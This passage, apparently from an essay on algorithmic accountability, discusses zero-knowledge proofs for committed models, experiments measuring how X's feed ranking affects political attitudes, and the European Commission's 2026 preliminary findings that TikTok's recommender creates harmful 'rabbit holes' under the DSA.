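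1. Before making any decisions, the lender publishes a *commitment* to its model, a short string of characters computed from the parameters and a secret random number. Nobody can work out the model from the string, but the lender can't switch to another model without the mismatch showing.
2. It commits to each applicant's data in the same way.
3. With each decision, it supplies a *zero-knowledge proof*, which establishes that the committed model produces this score from the committed data but reveals nothing else about either.
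4. The applicant, or a court acting for her, runs a short program that accepts a valid proof and rejects a false one.

The method works for both a neural network and a set of three if-then rules, because the proof is about arithmetic. It would reveal whether a lender had secretly used a harsher model for some applicants or changed its rule after seeing who had applied.

Random choices need extra care because a lender could train a model with one random seed after another until it got one that rejected someone it disliked. Kroll and colleagues propose making the randomness verifiable, for example by combining a number that the organisation commits to beforehand with one that an outside party draws later. This prevents the organisation from exploiting the choice between equally accurate models, though the choice is still arbitrary.

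In 2023, Daniel Kang and colleagues proposed in *Empowering Users to Verify Twitter's Algorithmic Integrity with zkml* that Twitter publish such proofs for its ranking. The proofs could settle whether X's servers run the code it publishes, without X having to release the real model. But proving a computation takes far more computing power than performing it, and X ranks thousands of posts each time someone opens the app. Proofs for a random sample of feeds would be more realistic.

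A proof that a system applied the same rule to everyone can't show that the rule is a good one. Rotterdam's fraud model would probably have met that standard, because it scored every welfare recipient with the same 500 decision trees.

Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford, who study technology and the media, object more broadly in *Seeing Without Knowing* (2018), listing ten limitations of transparency as a way of holding systems to account. Disclosure achieves little if the people who learn about a problem have no power to change it. For example, a user who thinks X's published weights favour replies too heavily can only complain or leave. An organisation can also hide what matters by releasing too much, and a system can change faster than outsiders can study it.

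Ananny and Crawford recommend looking *across* a system, at the people, companies and incentives around the code, as well as inside it. The dieting videos in the earlier example reached the teenager because she was ill, advertisers pay for attention, and creators had found that such videos spread. Even someone who could read the network's parameters wouldn't learn any of this from them.

### Testing results

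Another approach is to test the outcomes of a ranking instead of its procedure. US federal agencies adopted a simple test for this in 1978. If one group's selection rate is less than four-fifths of the highest group's rate, the agencies treat this as a sign of possible discrimination. Suppose a ranking of job applicants leads to interviews for 60 of 100 men and 45 of 100 women. The ratio is 45/60 = 0.75, which is below 0.8, so the employer may have to justify the ranking. The calculation is the same whether a manager, a formula or a neural network ranked the applicants.

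Researchers normally need an experiment to find out what a feed's ranking does to its users, because a feed has no equivalent of a hiring system's list of people who got the job. Three recent experiments studied the platform that is now X, and each changed or compared something different.

*Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023; final version in PNAS Nexus, 2025) compared posts in Twitter users' personalised feeds with those they would have seen in a chronological feed of accounts they followed. In February 2023, about 800 users installed a browser extension that collected the top ten posts from each feed, then answered questions about both sets. Among political posts, 62% of those in the personalised feed expressed anger, compared with 52% in the chronological feed, and 46% expressed hostility towards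 the other political side, compared with 38%.

Users said that the hostile posts made them feel worse about their opponents, and they didn't prefer the political posts that the algorithm had selected. This weakens the common defence that a feed only gives people what they want. When the researchers instead ranked posts by how much users said they wanted to see them, the feed contained less anger and hostility, though possibly more content that agreed with what users already believed.

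The study shows what the ranking selected and how people reacted at the time, but not whether anyone's views changed. It also can't identify which part of the system caused the extra anger. The cause could be the weight on replies, posts by strangers (which the chronological feed doesn't include), or something the model had learned.

In *Reranking Partisan Animosity in Algorithmic Social Media Feeds Alters Affective Polarization* (Science, 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder posts after X had ranked them. A language model identified posts that expressed hostility to the other party or support for undemocratic practices, and the extension moved them up or down. The experiment lasted ten days during the 2024 US presidential campaign and had 1,256 participants, some of whom saw their feed in its usual order.

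| Change to the feed | Feelings towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100 |
|---|---|
| Hostile posts moved down | about 2.1 points warmer |
| Hostile posts moved up | about 2.5 points colder |

Two points is a small change for one person, but the researchers estimate that the US population normally takes about three years to change that much. Because they assigned the feeds at random, this is strong evidence that the order of posts affects how people feel about their opponents. The experiment doesn't show that X's own ranking makes people more hostile than some other ranking would, because the researchers compared X's order only with their own modifications of it. They also didn't measure whether the effect would last for months.

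The experiment needed no help from X and no knowledge of its model, because the extension used X's ranking only as input. Given the result, if X wanted its users to dislike each other less, it could move these posts down without finding out why its model had put them at the top.

In 2023, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues randomly assigned almost 5,000 active US users of X to the algorithmic feed or the chronological one for seven weeks (*The Political Effects of X's Feed Algorithm*, Nature, 2026). Users who switched from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one became more conservative on several questions. They were about 5 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans emphasise, and about 7 points less likely to view Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, favourably. Their party identification and their hostility to the other side did not change significantly.

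Switching from the algorithmic feed to the chronological one had no comparable effect. The researchers' explanation is that the algorithm had shown people more conservative posts and fewer from traditional news media, and that some users had then followed conservative activists. These users kept following the activists after the switch, so they still saw the activists' posts in their chronological feed.

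If an algorithm's influence survives in the list of accounts that people follow, turning it off is a poor test of what it did when it was on. This may explain why an earlier experiment by Guess, Malhotra and colleagues (2023), *How Do Social Media Feed Algorithms Affect Attitudes and Behavior in an Election Campaign?*, found no significant effect on political attitudes when it moved Facebook and Instagram users from the algorithmic feed to a chronological one for three months in 2020. The result may therefore not mean that the algorithms had no political effect, although people sometimes read it that way.

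The Nature study comes closest to describing a mechanism, but that mechanism is in the users rather than the ranking. The reason the ranking favoured conservative posts is as unclear as it was in 2021, when Twitter left the same question open. X has also replaced its ranking since the experiment, so the results may not apply to Phoenix. To find out, someone would have to repeat the experiment, and probably do so again after the next major change.

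### The case against TikTok

European regulators have recently used this kind of evidence against a company. In a press release of 6 November 2026, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, the European Commission announced that TikTok's recommender appears to violate the DSA because it leads users into "rabbit holes". The more someone interacts with one type of video, the more of that type the feed recommends, even if the videos are about sadness, isolation or body image.

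Officials say the EU's accusation against TikTok is the first time an EU regulator has directly challenged a major platform's engagement-based recommendations (Martin, 2026, *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’*). TikTok has 170 million users in the EU, according to Verfassungsblog's *Just One More Video…* (2026).

*Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?* (Isola, 2026) explains that the case concerns two duties of platforms with more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess, at least once a year, the serious risks that their design creates, including risks to users' mental wellbeing. Article 35 requires them to reduce those risks with measures that are reasonable, proportionate and effective. Together, the articles require a platform to know how its recommendations affect people in general and to act on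 that knowledge, but not to explain why it recommended a particular video. A platform therefore can't use the opacity of its model as a defence.

A toy feed shows why such an effect is foreseeable even to someone who can't read the model. Suppose the feed divides tomorrow's videos among subjects in proportion to the time the user spent watching each one today. A user watches sad videos for 12 seconds on average and all others for 10. The ratio of sad videos to other videos then grows by a factor of 1.2 every day:

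| Day | Share of sad videos |
|---|---|
| Start | 10% |
| 5 | 22% |
| 10 | 41% |
| 20 | 81% |

A two-second difference in viewing time is enough for sad videos to take over the feed within three weeks. Suppose the user taps "not interested" on day 10, halving the ratio of sad videos to others. The share of sad videos falls from 41% to 26% but returns to 41% about four days later, because viewing time still affects the ranking. TikTok's real system is far more complicated and includes measures against this, which the Commission considers too weak.

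### What the Commission found

Society for Computers & Law's *TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed under scrutiny* summarises two criticisms of those measures: TikTok's attempts to diversify the feed don't sufficiently reduce how often users see similar videos, and the "not interested" button may not be enough to change the feed, because the algorithm gives more weight to viewing time than to users' explicit choices. According to Martin, officials told journalists that refreshing the feed helps only briefly and that the button stops working after a while.

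The Commission obtained internal documents and data from TikTok and analysed around 20,000 videos with the help of psychologists, psychiatrists and experts in system design. Its investigators deliberately examined videos that were legal and within TikTok's own rules, such as "what I eat in a day". Each video may be harmless on its own, so the accusation is about repetition, which only the ranking can cause. One official said the testing "didn't really need access to the exact algorithm".

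Martin also reports that TikTok had identified some of the same problems in its own risk assessments but, in the Commission's view, had failed to analyse them properly. This matters for Matthias's argument because a company that has written down a risk can't credibly claim later that the behaviour of its learning system was unforeseeable.

Martin also cites a Bloomberg report about an internal TikTok review, which is not part of the announced findings but is relevant to what TikTok could have known. According to the report, TikTok kept about 10% of its users as a control group and did not give them design changes meant to prevent repeated exposure to harmful subjects. A company can use such a group to measure how much its safeguards help without interpreting any parameters. But this also leaves millions of people without the safeguards, which is hard to defend for longer than the test requires.

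The Commission has published only a summary of its findings, and it keeps its testing methods secret so that platforms can't game them. TikTok can examine the evidence, but the public cannot yet judge how large the effect is or how many users it harms. The findings are also narrower than the debate about rabbit holes. Világgazdaság's *Nyúlüregbe ránt a TikTok* (2026), citing Politico, reports that when asked about radicalisation, an official said the investigation had focused on mental health because the evidence was strongest there.

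### The changes and TikTok's reply

The Commission wants TikTok to redesign the feed. As the Society for Computers & Law lists them, the possible measures are:

- relying more on the preferences that users state explicitly;
- no longer using viewing time as a signal for recommendations;
- making user controls easier to find and use;
- testing the algorithm regularly.

All of these are within the company's power, however opaque the model is. An engineer who can't explain any particular recommendation can still stop the system from optimising for viewing time.

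It is less certain whether the changes would work. Milli and colleagues' results suggest that ranking by stated preferences would make a feed less angry, but they studied political posts on Twitter. Someone with an eating disorder may sincerely say she wants to see dieting videos. If TikTok stopped using viewing time to rank videos but kept using likes, the feed could learn much the same pattern from the likes. The demand for regular testing is therefore a good one, since nobody can tell from the design alone how far a retrained model will return to the old behaviour.

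The DSA already requires large platforms to offer a feed without personalisation. Infobae's *La Unión Europea acusó a TikTok de empujar a sus usuarios* (2026) reports that an official told Politico only 0.2% of TikTok's users choose it. The option therefore protects few of them, perhaps because people like the personalised feed or because few know there is an alternative.

TikTok rejects the findings. Cybernews' *EU finds TikTok’s recommendation algorithm in breach of DSA* quotes a spokesperson who told Reuters that the Commission's statements are "fundamentally inaccurate" and distort the platform's architecture, and that TikTok gives users "direct and intuitive control" over what they see. The statement doesn't specify which claims are wrong. To persuade the Commission that it has misunderstood the system, TikTok will have to describe how the system works and show, for example, that tapping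 "not interested" has a lasting effect. Describing the architecture alone won't be enough, because the accusation concerns what the feed does.

### Where the case stands

The findings are still preliminary. As of 24 November 2026, Infobae reported no final decision or fine. TikTok can inspect the file, reply in writing and offer changes that the Commission might accept instead of a penalty. The Commission will also consult a board of national regulators. If the Commission confirms the findings, it can fine TikTok up to 6% of its worldwide annual turnover.

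The maximum fine is unclear because neither TikTok nor its parent company, ByteDance, publishes its revenue. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *The EU Wants to Label 'Addictive Design' a Systemic Risk*, mentions a report that ByteDance hoped to make up to $186 billion in 2025, and 6% of that would be about $11 billion. But Ströbele Romero (2026), in *EU-Kommission hält TikTok-Feed für schädlich*, reports that the Commission's earlier fines were much lower than the maximum and that it says it wants to fix the problem, not punish TikTok. She adds that such proceedings have no fixed deadlines.

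This investigation began in February 2024 and has produced several sets of findings. In February 2026, the Commission criticized features such as infinite scroll and autoplay. IT-Online's *European Commission calls out TikTok's 'addictive' algorithm* (2026) reports the Commission's view that TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, including how much time minors spend on the app at night. Findings about minors' accounts followed in July. Infobae, citing Politico's count, reports that the Commission has now accused TikTok five times of breaking its rules and has never fined it.

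A case can also end in binding commitments, so that record does not necessarily mean that nobody is holding TikTok to account. On 30 November 2026, the Commission accepted commitments from Meta about how people report illegal content on Facebook and Instagram. The Brussels Times' *EU forces Meta to streamline challenges to Facebook and Instagram moderation* reports that the reporting tool must be accessible within two clicks, down from 11 to 20. TikTok settled a dispute over advertising transparency in a similar way in December 2025.

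Anyone with a phone can count clicks, but a promise by TikTok to stop creating rabbit holes is much harder to check. The Commission would have to decide how many similar videos in a row are too many, and for whom, then test the feed again whenever TikTok retrained its model.

In September 2026, the European Commission proposed the KIDS Act, which would prohibit platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children. Martin reports that the TikTok investigation directly inspired this provision. A ban on certain signals is easier to enforce than a duty to reduce harm, because inspectors can look for the signals in the code and configuration files. But the word "solely" could weaken the provision considerably if a platform can comply by adding one explicit preference to a long list of engagement signals.

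### Who gets to look

The Commission had legal powers to demand documents and two and a half years to develop its testing tools. Independent researchers have much less, which is why both Milli's and Piccardi's teams used browser extensions. An extension can record and reorder what reaches the user's screen, but it can't remove one signal from the ranking system and rerun it, which is the test most likely to reveal what causes an effect.

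Article 40 of the DSA is supposed to give outsiders more information about these systems. The Commission can require a large platform to explain the design, logic and testing of its recommender system. Vetted researchers can request internal data to study the risks that Article 34 covers, and others can get access to data already public on the platform. EU Reporter's *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok and Meta in breach of their transparency obligations* (2025) reports that in October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that TikTok and Meta had failed to give researchers adequate access to public data. Two months later, the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for the same failure.

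Without that access, outsiders can check TikTok's claim that its controls work, or the Commission's claim that they don't, only by recruiting volunteers or creating test accounts.
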